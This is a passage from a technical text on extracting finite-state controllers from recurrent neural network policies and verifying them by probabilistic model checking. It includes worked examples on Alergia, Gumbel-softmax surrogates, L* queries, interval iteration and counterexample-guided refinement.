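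If the robot in B had instead gone 4 times and stopped 10 times, the difference would grow to 0.40, which is still below the limit. Alergia would merge a node where the robot usually goes with one where it usually stops, and in the merged model the robot would go about half the time in both situations.

Lexpop uses a chi-squared test instead. It computes the counts expected if both nodes had the same action probabilities, then adds up the squared deviations from those counts, each divided by the expected count. For two actions, a total above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

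| | B: 10 go, 4 stop | B: 4 go, 10 stop |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "go" in A and in B | 0.68 and 0.71 | 0.68 and 0.29 |
| Hoeffding test (limit 0.65) | 0.03, merge | 0.40, merge |
| Chi-squared test (limit 3.84) | 0.04, merge | 5.39, keep apart |

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution and any sample size, so its limit is very loose. In this example, the limit is nearly four standard deviations of the difference, compared with about two for the chi-squared test, so the Hoeffding test needs almost four times as many visits to detect the same difference. Hudák and colleagues report that the chi-squared test distinguishes memory nodes better but produces slightly larger controllers and longer verification times. The chi-squared test also becomes unreliable for very small counts, which are common near the leaves of a prefix tree.

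Merging too many nodes is a known problem when data are scarce. Von Berg and Aichernig ran the Hoeffding version on 200 short runs of a simulated car alarm with an occasional fault, and the learned model had one state too few. If a node has no record for some observation, it passes the test for that observation automatically, because there is no evidence against the merge. Alergia therefore fills gaps in the record as freely as the table minimizer in the previous section, with the same risk. If a node was recorded only on a clear road, the robot may take its reaction to obstacles from another node that matched it there.

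### What the convergence guarantee requires

Unlike the quantized bottleneck, Alergia has a convergence guarantee. In the 2016 paper, Mao and colleagues prove that if a finite machine of the right type generated the data, the algorithm eventually recovers its structure exactly, except that it merges nodes that behave identically. For any requirement in linear temporal logic, the probability computed on the learned machine then converges to the true value.

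The proof assumes that the runs have random lengths, that inputs are uniformly random, and that the test requires stronger evidence to reject as data accumulate. For the strongest form of the result, $\varepsilon$ must shrink like $1/N^r$ for some $r > 2$, where $N$ is the number of runs. With a thousand runs and $r = 3$, $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, and the limit in the robot example rises to 1.57. Two frequencies cannot differ by more than 1, so the test would accept every pair of nodes with those visit counts. Mao and colleagues warn that such small values can make the learned model too simple, and suggest that a weaker guarantee with a larger $\varepsilon$ may be preferable.

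Hudák and colleagues state that Alergia converges to the finite controller underlying a recurrent network if such a controller exists. This condition matters because ordinary training does not ensure it. For example, a network may become slightly more likely to stop with every step it takes, without ever levelling off completely. Each step count is then a different memory value with a different action distribution. More data will let the test separate more of these values, so the controller will keep growing instead of converging.

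Lexpop also departs from the proof's conditions. Its observations come from the environment and are not uniformly random, and its test differs from the one Mao and colleagues analysed. Hudák and colleagues did not tune Alergia's settings, so the significance level presumably stays fixed as the data grow. A test with a fixed level keeps rejecting a small share of pairs that really match, which produces superfluous nodes however long the recording is. These nodes do little harm to a controller's behaviour, but they mean the theorem probably doesn't cover Lexpop's version as it stands.

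Even where the guarantee applies, the amount of data needed depends on the property. Mao and colleagues give the example of a fair coin that the algorithm learns as very slightly biased towards heads. The two coins give nearly the same probability for almost any short-term property. But over a very long run, the probability that the share of heads exceeds the midpoint between the two coins' averages is close to 0 for the fair coin and close to 1 for the learned one.

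### A surrogate network with a chosen number of nodes

Alergia has trouble with large observation spaces. One Lexpop benchmark, a pursuit game called "evade", has 158,000 observations, so each appears only six or seven times on average in a million steps, and those appearances are spread over all the nodes of the tree. A neural network can do better because it can generalize between similar observations. Hudák and colleagues therefore train a surrogate, a second network that imitates the first but whose memory is one of $|N|$ nodes, a number the engineer chooses. They call it a self-interpretable Gumbel-softmax network, or SIG.

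SIG is designed to address three faults that its designers see in quantized bottlenecks. One is that the number of possible codes grows exponentially with the number of units, so ten three-level units allow 59,049 codes. SIG gives each node its own unit, so ten units mean ten nodes. A policy visits few of the possible codes, so the exponential growth matters most when someone wants to fill in the whole transition table.

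Quantized bottlenecks also have no random memory updates, since rounding always sends the same input to the same code. Random updates can reduce the number of nodes a controller needs, as random actions did for the cook with the broken lamp. For example, a controller can wait an average of six steps using a single node that it leaves with probability 1/6 at each step, although the actual wait varies a lot.

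The last fault is the biased gradient of the straight-through estimator. SIG replaces the rounding with a random choice that training can differentiate. At each step the surrogate computes a vector $p$ of unnormalized log-probabilities, one for each possible next node. To draw a node from this distribution, it is enough to add an independent random number $g_i$ from the standard Gumbel distribution to each entry and pick the largest sum. Picking the largest is again a jump with no useful slope, so SIG uses a smooth version during training:

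$$m = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{p + g}{\tau}\right).$$

The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how even the weights are. Suppose the next node should be 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the random numbers are 0.2, 1.1 and 0.5. Node 2 then has the largest sum of log-probability and random number, although node 1 has the largest sum in 60% of draws. At $\tau = 1$ the weights are 0.41, 0.50 and 0.09, which blends the three nodes. At $\tau = 0.1$ they are 0.11, 0.89 and almost 0, which is close to choosing node 2 alone.

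Training gradually lowers the temperature along a cosine curve. At a high temperature the gradients are smooth, but the softened network can store extra information in the exact proportions of the blend, which a finite controller cannot do. At a low temperature the memory is nearly discrete, but the gradients become erratic. The method therefore only partly solves the gradient problem. Its gradients are correct for the softened network, and the engineer relies on that network being close to the discrete one by the end of training.

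The surrogate learns to predict the recorded actions from the recorded observations. Its cross-entropy loss penalizes it for giving a low probability to the action the policy took. The surrogate is larger than the policy network it copies because Hudák and colleagues wanted it to express as much of the policy as possible without memory. They also randomly disable parts of its recurrent layer during training so that it relies on memory no more than it has to. They tried using SIG as the policy during reinforcement learning too, but the discrete memory hampered exploration and learning was much slower. Koul and colleagues had found much the same on Atari.

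### Reading off the complete table

Once training ends, Lexpop builds the controller by querying the surrogate. For every node $n$ and every observation $z$ it does the following:

1. It encodes $n$ as a vector with a 1 in the position of that node and 0 everywhere else.
2. It feeds this vector and $z$ into the surrogate, which returns a distribution over actions and an internal hidden state.
3. It passes the hidden state to the bottleneck layer, which returns a distribution over next nodes.
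4. It enters the two distributions in the controller's action rule and update rule.

Finally, the procedure deletes nodes that the controller cannot reach from the start. For "evade" with three nodes, it takes 474,000 queries, which is little computation for a network of this size.

The resulting table has no empty cells, so the controller has a rule for every situation the model checker considers. But many entries are for pairs of node and observation that never occurred in the recorded runs. For these pairs the surrogate extrapolates, and its output was never compared with the original network's during training. The extrapolation may well be reasonable, since neighbouring observations often call for the same action, but it may also be wrong in exactly the rare situations where accidents happen. Lexpop does not check these entries against the original network. The model checker still computes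 the correct number for the extracted controller, which follows the surrogate in those cells.

The engineer also has less control with Alergia than with SIG. Neither the size of Alergia's controllers nor the extraction time is easy to control, and across the seven single-model benchmarks the controllers had between 4 and 20 nodes on average, depending on the data. Hudák and colleagues limited SIG to three nodes on these benchmarks, and its controllers used all three. They raised the limit to ten for the larger problems with many model variants, where the controllers used between 5 and 10 nodes on average.

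Extraction took between two and eight minutes, after about 23 minutes of training. The controller's size matters more for the model checker, because a maze with 4,800 states gives up to 96,000 state-node pairs with Alergia's 20 nodes and up to 14,400 with SIG's three. In the worst case, verification took six times as long with Alergia as with SIG. The verified values were mostly similar, and SIG's were better on a few models. Unlike Alergia, SIG has no convergence guarantee, but the conditions on Alergia's guarantee make this less of a disadvantage.

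### Clustering the hidden states

If the network's internals are accessible, a simpler option than a bottleneck or a surrogate is to collect the hidden states from many runs, group them into $k$ clusters and make each cluster a memory node. In *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024) compared this method with two kinds of quantized bottleneck on POMDPs whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals.

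Galesloot and colleagues compared k-means++ clustering with two bottlenecks. K-means++ spreads out $k$ starting centres, assigns every hidden state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats the last two steps. They trained one bottleneck on the recorded hidden states after training the policy, as Koul and colleagues did, and the other together with the policy. Over four environments with 20 random seeds each, k-means++ gave the best results overall. Training the bottleneck together with the policy sometimes did better but was less stable. They consider how best to extract a finite-state machine from a recurrent network an open problem.

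They fill the table much like Lexpop, which took the idea from them, but they query the policy network itself. For each node, they take a representative hidden state, run the network's update once for every observation, and record which cluster the result falls in. Each entry is therefore something the real network would do, though from a hidden state it may never reach.

Updating only a cluster's representative state can give the wrong transition. For example, suppose the timer from the previous section, which adds 0.2 at each step, runs from 0 to 1. With two clusters, the first contains 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and its centre is 0.2. One update from the centre gives 0.4, which is still in the first cluster, so the extracted controller stays in its first node forever, but the network leaves that cluster after three steps. Using more clusters would solve the problem, and so would a random update that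 leaves the node with probability 1/3. Galesloot and colleagues use deterministic updates, so they have to rely on the number of clusters.

### Asking the network instead of recording it

All these methods depend on whichever runs were recorded. But a trained network can be run on any input sequence, so an algorithm can choose the most informative ones. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) does this for networks that accept or reject strings. It uses Angluin's $L^*$ algorithm (1987), with the network as the teacher that answers the algorithm's queries.

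$L^*$ uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a particular string. The algorithm treats two prefixes as the same state until it finds a suffix that makes the network accept one and reject the other. Once its table of answers is consistent, it constructs a candidate automaton and makes an equivalence query, which checks whether the automaton agrees with the network on every string and returns a counterexample if it does not. Each counterexample leads to a finer automaton.

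Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network. Equivalence queries cannot be answered exactly in practice, so Weiss and colleagues approximate them by comparing the automaton that $L^*$ proposes with a second, cruder one, built by dividing the network's hidden-state space into regions. The division starts with a single region. When the two automata disagree about a string, the method runs the network on that string to find out which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string goes back to $L^*$ as a counterexample. If the division is too coarse, the method splits a region and compares again.

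Every counterexample is thus a real disagreement with the network, and every state of the final automaton reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour. A quantizer does not guarantee this, as with the 115-node machine extracted for a four-node grammar. Weiss and colleagues extracted the correct automaton for all seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds each, including the two that had been difficult for the bottleneck, but they trained their own, larger networks.

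They also tried k-means clustering on networks that recognize balanced parentheses. With up to 100 clusters, the resulting automata roughly followed the rule only to a nesting depth of three, while the query method reached a depth of eight. Galesloot and colleagues got good results, and the difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast. One wrong memory value is enough to misclassify a string, but a robot can often still reach its goal after a brief memory error.

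The method does not prove that the extracted automaton is equivalent to the network, because the two automata it compares can agree and both be wrong. In one experiment, extraction ended with a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. The method also works poorly on networks that have learned messy behaviour. One network classified simple email addresses perfectly on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, yet the algorithm soon found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After three minutes the proposed automaton had 134 states and was barely better than guessing, and the next refinement timed out. Such a failure is still useful for verification because it suggests that no small controller describes the network well.

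$L^*$ must be adapted for stochastic policies because it needs answers that are exactly equal or clearly different, and the action probabilities a policy returns are rarely identical for two histories. *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2019) addresses the same problem in learning models of random systems by replacing equality with a Hoeffding test like Alergia's. Unlike equality, compatibility under this test isn't transitive. For example, 0.5 may be compatible with 0.6 and 0.6 with 0.7, but not 0.5 with 0.7. The algorithm therefore groups histories around chosen representatives, and the groups become equivalence classes only in the limit of unlimited data. If the algorithm is too uncertain about a transition, it directs that transition to a special state labelled "chaos", which an engineer could treat in a safety check like the failure node in the previous section.

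## Composing the controller with the environment and model checking the result

A finite-state controller's probability of success or failure depends on its environment. For example, whether turning left is safe depends on where the agent is, and the controller doesn't contain that information. The engineer therefore combines the controller with the POMDP that models the environment. Each state of the composed model is a pair $(s, n)$ of an environment state and a memory node.

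### Pairs of states and nodes

In the pair $(s, n)$ the agent receives the observation $z = O(s)$. The controller then draws an action $a$, the environment moves to some state $s'$, and the controller moves to some node $n'$. The probability of one particular combination is the product of three numbers. Several actions can lead to the same new pair, so the formula adds up their products:

$$P\big((s', n') \mid (s, n)\big) = \sum_{a \in A} \alpha(a \mid n, z)\; T(s' \mid s, a)\; \delta(n' \mid n, z, a).$$

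Here $\delta(n' \mid n, z, a)$ is the probability that the memory update leads to $n'$. For a deterministic update it is 1 for one node and 0 for all others. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. A controller picks an action with probability 0.5, the action leads to a certain state with probability 0.6, and the controller then keeps its current node with probability 0.5. If no other action leads to that state, the transition has probability $0.5 \cdot 0.6 \cdot 0.5 = 0.15$. In Lexpop, the memory update ignores the action, so Hudák and colleagues can move $\delta$ outside the sum over actions. They average rewards over actions in the same way.

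The composed model has no action choices, because the sum has averaged over them. It also has no hidden information, because the model checker works with the full pair $(s, n)$. The agent's limited view affects the model only through the rules $\alpha$ and $\delta$, which treat two states with the same observation alike. Checking a given controller is therefore much easier than finding the best one.

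### A corridor, worked through

Suppose an agent sees a signal, either "left" or "right", each with probability 1/2. It then enters a corridor, where it spends at least one step and leaves after each step with probability 1/2. At the junction at the end, it hits a hazard unless it turns in the signalled direction.

A recurrent network with a single number $h$ as its memory controls the agent. It sets $h$ to $+1$ for "left" and $-1$ for "right", multiplies $h$ by 0.8 at every corridor step, and turns left at the junction if $h$ exceeds 0.3. An engineer inserts a quantizer into the loop that rounds $h$ to the nearest of $-1$, 0 and 1. After a "left" signal, the first corridor step changes $h$ from 1 to 0.8, and the quantizer rounds it back to 1. The same happens at every later step, so the controller never forgets the signal, although the network's own memory of it fades. The extracted controller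 has three nodes and starts in node 0:

| Node | On "left" | On "right" | On "corridor" | On "junction" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+$ | move to $+$ | move to $-$ | stay | turn left |
| $0$ | move to $+$ | move to $-$ | stay | turn right |
| $-$ | move to $+$ | move to $-$ | stay | turn right |

The environment has eight states. The signal, corridor and junction each need one state for "left" and one for "right", because the environment has to record which turn is correct. These six states are $S_L$, $S_R$, $C_L$, $C_R$, $J_L$ and $J_R$. The other two are the final states, safe and hazard. The agent cannot tell $C_L$ from $C_R$ or $J_L$ from $J_R$.

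Eight states and three nodes give 24 pairs, but the agent can reach only eight of them. After a "left" signal the composed chain has these transitions:

| From | To |
|---|---|
| $(S_L, 0)$ | $(C_L, +)$ with probability 1 |
| $(C_L, +)$ | $(C_L, +)$ with probability 1/2, $(J_L, +)$ with probability 1/2 |
| $(J_L, +)$ | $(\mathit{safe}, +)$ with probability 1 |

The transitions after a "right" signal mirror these, with node $-$ in place of $+$. Let $x(s,n)$ be the probability of ever hitting the hazard from a pair. It is 1 in the hazard state and 0 in the safe state, so $x(J_L, +) = x(\mathit{safe}, +) = 0$. In the corridor,

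$$x(C_L, +) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, x(C_L, +) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, x(J_L, +), \quad \text{so} \quad x(C_L, +) = x(J_L, +) = 0.$$

The same equations hold on the right. The total is $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = 0$, so the controller never hits the hazard. This result does not hold for the network, which hits the hazard with probability 1/64.

A forgetful controller gives a less trivial number. Suppose that at every corridor step it drops to node 0 with probability 0.1. Node 0 always turns right, so after a "left" signal the pairs $(C_L, 0)$ and $(J_L, 0)$ lead to the hazard with certainty. The equation becomes

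$$x(C_L, +) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(0.9\, x(C_L, +) + 0.1\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(0.9 \cdot 0 + 0.1\big) = 0.45\, x(C_L, +) + 0.1,$$

which gives $x(C_L, +) = 2/11$. Forgetting a "right" signal does no harm, so the total hazard probability is $1/11$, or 0.091.

The formula above updates the memory using the observation the agent had before it acted. Junges and colleagues point out that other definitions use the observation after the action. Both conventions are legitimate, but a table extracted under one gives a different chain under the other. In the corridor, the signal is the first observation, so an update that uses only the observation after each action would miss the signal. The controller would stay in node 0 and always turn right, and the model checker would correctly compute a hazard probability of 1/2 for the wrong chain. Junges and colleagues convert between the conventions by adding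 an intermediate state after every action, which gives the memory an extra step to update.

### Missing entries, open choices and uncertain probabilities

The composed model is a Markov chain only if the controller's table is complete and the environment's probabilities are known. Suppose the corridor light fails at 1% of corridor steps, and the agent then sees "dark" instead of "corridor". If no recorded run included a dark step, the table has no entries for that observation. An engineer can fill in the missing entries with one of the repairs described earlier. If they are left open, the composed model is an MDP with a choice of three next nodes at every dark step, and the model checker computes the highest hazard probability over all possible choices.

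In the worst case, a single dark step permanently switches the controller to the wrong node. The probability $y$ of getting through the corridor without a dark step satisfies $y = 0.99\,(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 y)$, so $y = 0.980$. The hazard probability is therefore at most 0.0198, whatever the missing entries are. If the requirement allows a 5% risk, it can be verified without determining what the network does on dark steps.

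This bound is slightly pessimistic. The model checker treats every dark step as a free choice that can depend on the true state of the environment, so it can pick the harmful node in each corridor. A real table has one entry for each node and observation, and that entry applies in every environment state with that observation. For example, an entry that moves node $+$ to node 0 does harm after a "left" signal, but after a "right" signal it can correct an earlier dark step that wrongly moved the agent to $+$. The worst actual table has a hazard probability of 0.0197. The gap is tiny here but could be large in a model where many states share an observation. The bound is never too low, because the free choices include every table.

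Junges and colleagues also leave choices open, but to find the best controller of a given size rather than to bound the worst case. They copy every POMDP state once per controller node and make each combination of an action and a next node an available choice. These choices must not depend on the hidden state, because the agent cannot observe it, and this restriction makes the problem hard. A worst-case bound is easy to compute because it can ignore the restriction.

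Nondeterminism can also come from the environment. If a person decides when the agent may leave the corridor, and their behavior is unknown, the engineer can replace the probability of 1/2 with a nondeterministic choice. Avoiding the hazard is equivalent to reaching safety in the original chain, but not in this MDP. The never-forgetting controller still has a hazard probability of 0, but its guaranteed probability of getting out safely drops from 1 to 0 because the person may keep it in the corridor forever.

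Sometimes the engineer knows only a range for each transition probability, as in the POMDPs of Galesloot and colleagues. The model checker then uses the worst values within the ranges of this interval model. If the agent leaves the corridor with a probability $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6 per step, the forgetful controller has a hazard probability of

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9p},$$

which ranges from 0.078 to 0.109. The worst case is $p = 0.4$, because a longer stay leaves more time to forget. Composition adds some pessimism here as well. One uncertain probability in the environment appears in several pairs, one for each node, and the standard algorithms choose its value separately in each. Intervals can also enclose the network's hidden state, which is a different technique for a different purpose.

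### Graph analysis and linear equations

A model checker usually starts with the graph of the composed model, which shows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. It searches backwards from the target states to find every pair that can reach them. All other pairs reach the target with probability exactly 0. A similar search finds the pairs that reach the target with probability exactly 1, which are those that cannot reach a probability-0 pair without first passing through the target.

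In the corridor, the backward search starts from the hazard and finds pairs such as $(J_L, 0)$ and $(C_L, 0)$, where the controller has the wrong memory. It never reaches a starting pair, so the answer of 0 needs no arithmetic and has no rounding error. The answer also doesn't depend on the exact probabilities, so it would still be 0 if the agent left the corridor with probability 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0.5.

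The graph search also ensures that the linear equations for a Markov chain have exactly one solution, because it sets dead ends such as the ruined soufflé to 0.

For small chains, a program can solve the equations directly by eliminating one unknown after another, and with exact fractions the result has no error. But the number of operations can grow with the cube of the number of states, which would be about $10^{19}$ for two million states, so large models need an iterative method.

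Value iteration is the most widely used method. It starts with 1 at the target and 0 at every undecided state, then repeatedly replaces each state's value with the weighted average of its successors' values. After $k$ rounds, each value is the probability of reaching the target within $k$ steps. In an MDP, the method takes the largest or smallest average over the available actions. For the forgetful controller, the value of $(C_L, +)$ goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.145 and 0.165, and approaches 2/11, or about 0.182.

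### When value iteration stops too early

The values approach the right answer from below but may never reach it, so the program needs a stopping rule. According to *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), the usual rule is to stop when the values from two successive rounds differ by less than the desired accuracy. This works well for the forgetful controller, where the remaining error is always about 0.8 times the last change.

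Stopping value iteration once the value changes by less than the desired accuracy fails badly for processes that settle slowly. Suppose a robot patrols a building, and at each step it crashes with probability $10^{-7}$, completes its job with the same probability, and otherwise carries on. By symmetry, it eventually crashes with probability 1/2. With a desired accuracy of $10^{-6}$, value iteration computes $10^{-7}$ in the first round and stops, because the value has changed by less than $10^{-6}$. The remaining error is about five million times that change.

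A stricter accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because a slow enough robot can still make the program stop too early. Measuring the change relative to the current value doesn't solve it either. In this example, the program would then stop after about 912,000 rounds and report 0.083. Both stopping rules give a result that is too low, which is dangerous because it understates the probability of an accident. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) calls value iteration unsound with either rule for this reason.

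Haddad and Monmege's remedy, interval iteration, runs the same calculation on two sets of values, one that starts at 0 for every undecided state and rises, and one that starts at 1 and falls. The true probability always lies between them, so the gap is a proven bound on the error, and the program can stop when it is small. If the gap is below $2\varepsilon$, the midpoint is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability.

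For the patrolling robot, the gap after $k$ rounds is $(1 - 2 \cdot 10^{-7})^k$, and it takes about 66 million rounds to fall below $2 \cdot 10^{-6}$. Kohlen and colleagues prove a general limit on the number of rounds. Let $\eta$ be the smallest transition probability in the model, and let $I$ be a number of steps within which every state has some chance of reaching a final state, whatever actions the agent picks. After $i \cdot I$ rounds the gap is at most

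$$(1 - \eta^{I})^{i}.$$

For the robot, this guarantees success after about 131 million rounds, twice as many as needed. The limit can be extremely high for larger models, but Kohlen and colleagues report that the method usually converges much faster.

Interval iteration needs some preparation in an MDP because of end components, which are sets of states in which suitable actions can keep the agent permanently. The upper values in an end component can stay at 1 because each state takes its value from a neighbour that also has the value 1. To compute the lowest probability of reaching the target, the model checker can set all such states to 0, since the agent could stay there and never arrive. To compute the highest probability, it merges each end component into a single state, because an agent inside can always get to whichever exit is best. A composed model with missing table entries needs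 end components merged when the target is a hazard and set to 0 when it is a goal.

*Sound Value Iteration* takes a different route that can be much faster. Along with the probability $x_k(s)$ of reaching the target within $k$ steps, it computes the probability $y_k(s)$ that the outcome is still undecided. Let $v_{\max}$ be the highest true value of any undecided state. From the state that has this value, the agent either reaches the target within $k$ steps or is still undecided and can do no better than $v_{\max}$. So $v_{\max} \leq x_k + y_k\, v_{\max}$ at that state, which gives

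$$v_{\max} \leq \max_s \frac{x_k(s)}{1 - y_k(s)}.$$

The same argument with the minimum gives a lower bound. For the robot, $x_1$ is $10^{-7}$ and $1 - y_1$ is $2 \cdot 10^{-7}$, so both bounds equal 1/2 after one round. The approach also helps with expected rewards, where interval iteration has no obvious initial upper bound.

Rounding also causes errors, because computers store most fractions only approximately. Kohlen and colleagues round every lower value down and every upper value up, so the true answer stays between them. The two values may then never come as close as the user wants, but any interval the program returns is correct. They proved this down to the low-level code with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and their implementation runs about as fast as ordinary model checkers. They did this partly because existing methods had errors.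 The published pseudocode for sound value iteration had a small omission that showed up on only one of 78 benchmark models, and one model checker's version of interval iteration for expected rewards never finished on some inputs.

According to *Sound Value Iteration*, both PRISM and Storm used ordinary value iteration by default in 2018. Carr and colleagues describe the model-checking result as a hard guarantee about the extracted controller, but this is true only if the solver's error bound is also guaranteed. The error in their experiments was probably small, since an agent on a small grid reaches its goal or crashes fairly quickly. A controller that runs for months with a tiny risk per step is much more like the patrolling robot, and simulation is least useful in that case. For such a controller, the engineer should explicitly select a sound method. A requirement such as "at most 10%"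 is then proved only if the upper end of the computed interval is at most 0.1.

### Requirements about the order of events

Some requirements in linear temporal logic reduce directly to reachability. To check "avoid obstacles until reaching the goal", the model checker only has to treat a collision as final and compute the probability of reaching the goal. Other requirements concern behaviour that never ends. In Slippery, a benchmark from Carr and colleagues, an agent on a slippery grid must travel forever between two places, $G_1$ and $G_2$, without hitting an obstacle.

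For such requirements, the model checker translates the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine that reads what happens and keeps track of progress. The Slippery requirement needs four states:

- "waiting for $G_1$", the initial state;
- "waiting for $G_2$";
- "round completed", which the automaton enters on reaching $G_2$ and which otherwise works like "waiting for $G_1$";
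- "failed", which it enters on a collision and never leaves.

A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs of state sets $(L_i, K_i)$. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits some state in $L_i$ infinitely often and visits $K_i$ only finitely often. This example needs only one pair, with $L$ containing "round completed" and $K$ containing "failed".

The model checker adds the automaton to the composed model, so each state becomes a triple $(s, n, q)$ of environment state, memory node and automaton state. A finite Markov chain eventually enters a set of states that it cannot leave, and then visits every state in that set infinitely often. The run satisfies the formula if this final set contains a state from some $L_i$ and none from the matching $K_i$. The probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the probability of reaching such a set, which the methods above can compute.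 In an MDP, end components take the place of these final sets.

The automaton tracks the true state of the environment, including facts the agent cannot observe. This is harmless in verification because the automaton only monitors the run and does not influence the controller. The automaton does make the model larger. In the worst case, its number of states is doubly exponential in the size of the formula, although good translation programs usually produce far fewer.

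Carr and colleagues also used this product to generate training data. They say this increased computing time by about 150%, but their table shows increases of 11% to 132% for Slippery and Delivery. The largest was for Slippery on a ten-by-ten grid, where the total time rose from 281 to 651 seconds.

### Sizes and times

The largest models of Carr and colleagues come from a benchmark called Navigation. An agent has to cross a square grid without hitting fixed obstacles or a randomly moving one. On a grid with side $c$, the agent and the moving obstacle can each be in $c^2$ places, which gives $c^4$ environment states. The table combines figures from their 2019 and 2021 papers:

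| Grid side | $c^4$ | Reported states, no memory | Reported states, eight nodes | Total time with an extracted controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 1,088 | 53,477 | 160 s |
| 5 | 625 | 2,725 | 133,413 | 312 s |
| 10 | 10,000 | 49,060 | 1,900,197 | 2,561 s |
| 20 | 160,000 | 798,040 | not reported | 8,173 s |
| 30 | 810,000 | 4,045,840 | not reported | 61,350 s |
| 40 | 2,560,000 | not reported | not reported | over 100,000 s |

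The state columns describe the controllers with handwritten memory updates. The times in the last column cover ten rounds of training, extraction and checking for controllers extracted with a quantized bottleneck.

Model checking takes a small part of the total time on small grids. On the five-by-five grid, it took 2.23 of the 311.65 seconds (0.7%), while training took 205.77 seconds and extracting the controller and building the composed chain took 80.21. Extraction and verification take a significantly larger share of the time as the model grows. On the 40-by-40 grid, the run exceeded the limit of 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours), which Carr and colleagues attribute mainly to the time needed to create and verify the chain. A program has to construct all the states before it can check them, and the irregular table of an extracted controller probably makes them harder to store compactly.

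The reported sizes are larger than they should be. Ten thousand environment states and eight nodes can form at most 80,000 pairs, yet the table lists 1.9 million states. Even without memory, the reported number is between four and five times $c^4$, approaching five as the grid grows. Carr and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Intermediate states are a likely explanation. Giving each situation four extra states, one for each move the agent may have chosen but not yet carried out, makes a model about five times as large. Junges and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote the 2019 paper, add such states on purpose because their tools work better when every state has at most two options. One of their models has 17 states, which would form 136 pairs with eight controller nodes, but it grows to 2,845 states.

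The growth pattern differs between the two, however. In the models of Junges and colleagues, doubling the number of nodes roughly quadruples the number of states, since every possible next node has to be available as an option. In the 2019 results of Carr and colleagues, it only doubles the number of states. For the ten-by-ten grid, the sizes reported with two, four and eight nodes all equal 237,524 times the number of nodes, plus five. That fits a fixed memory update with only one next node, but it still means nearly 24 states for every pair. Splitting each step twice could explain this, since it would give about 25, but nothing in the papers confirms it.

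Composing an extracted controller with the environment also sometimes produces more states than there are pairs of environment state and controller node. For the Grid benchmark with side 10, the 2020 paper by Carr and colleagues lists 100 environment states and a nine-node controller, which can form 900 pairs, but the 2021 paper lists 5,500 states for what appears to be the same run. For a maze with 38 states and a five-node controller, the 2021 paper lists 190 states, exactly the number of pairs.

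Intermediate states don't affect the probability of reaching a goal or a hazard, because they only divide one step into several. They would distort an expected number of steps unless the added steps were left out of the count. They also make the composed model slower to build and check, so the Navigation times may depend more on how the researchers encoded the model than on the size of the underlying problem.

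## Improving controllers with counterexamples and worst-case models

When a controller fails its check, an engineer can find the situations it handles badly, because the model checker computes the probability of success from every pair of environment state and memory node, not only from the start. Carr, Jansen and Topcu use this information in a loop. They train a network, extract a controller, check it, and then either retrain the network or give the next controller more memory.

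### Critical pairs

A pair of a memory node and a state is critical if the controller's chance of success from there is too low. Carr and colleagues call the set of critical pairs a counterexample. A single crash is enough to show that a controller violates the requirement "never crash", but not a requirement that allows crashes in 10% of runs, so the evidence has to be a set of situations.

Their example with the three "blue" states has five states in all. The agent starts in one of the blue ones, $s_0$, $s_1$ or $s_2$, with probability 1/3 each. The target, which it must reach with probability at least 0.9, is $s_3$, and $s_4$ is a dead end. These transitions reproduce all the probabilities and sample runs that they give:

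| State | On "up" | On "down" |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_4$ |
| $s_1$ | $s_1$ | $s_3$ |
| $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ |

A one-node controller that always goes up succeeds only from $s_2$, so it reaches the target with probability 1/3. Its critical pairs are node 0 with $s_0$ and node 0 with $s_1$. The two-node controller alternates between up and down. From $s_2$, it reaches the target on its first move. From $s_0$ or $s_1$, it is in $s_1$ after the first move and then goes down to the target. It therefore succeeds with probability 1.

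One memory node is enough for this example if the controller randomizes. A one-node controller that goes up with a probability $p$ below 1 never gets stuck in $s_1$, because it eventually goes down. It succeeds with probability $(1+2p)/3$, which is 0.93 for $p = 0.9$ and meets the requirement. The same holds for any deterministic transitions that fit the published numbers. Going up from $s_0$ or $s_1$ cannot lead to the dead end, because the two-node controller would then fail too. An agent that always goes up therefore stays in those two states forever, and going down occasionally is enough to get it out.

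### The entropy test

A controller can fail because the network never learned what to do, or because the controller has too few nodes to copy what the network does. More training data should help with an undertrained network, and more nodes should help with a controller that is too small. Carr and colleagues choose between these remedies by measuring entropy, which is how evenly a probability distribution is spread. For a distribution $\mu$ over the set of actions $A$, it is

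$$H(\mu) = -\sum_{a \in A} \mu(a) \log_{|A|} \mu(a).$$

The entropy is 0 if the controller always picks the same action and 1 if it picks all actions equally often. With four actions, an even split between two of them gives 0.5. The researchers average the entropy over all critical pairs and compare the average with a threshold (0.5 in their example).

If the average is above the threshold, the controller's choices are close to arbitrary where they matter most. The network is probably extrapolating to inputs it never saw in training, so they retrain it on new data. If the average is low, they allow one more memory node and extract the controller again. Once the controller has the maximum number of nodes, they retrain the network whatever the average is.

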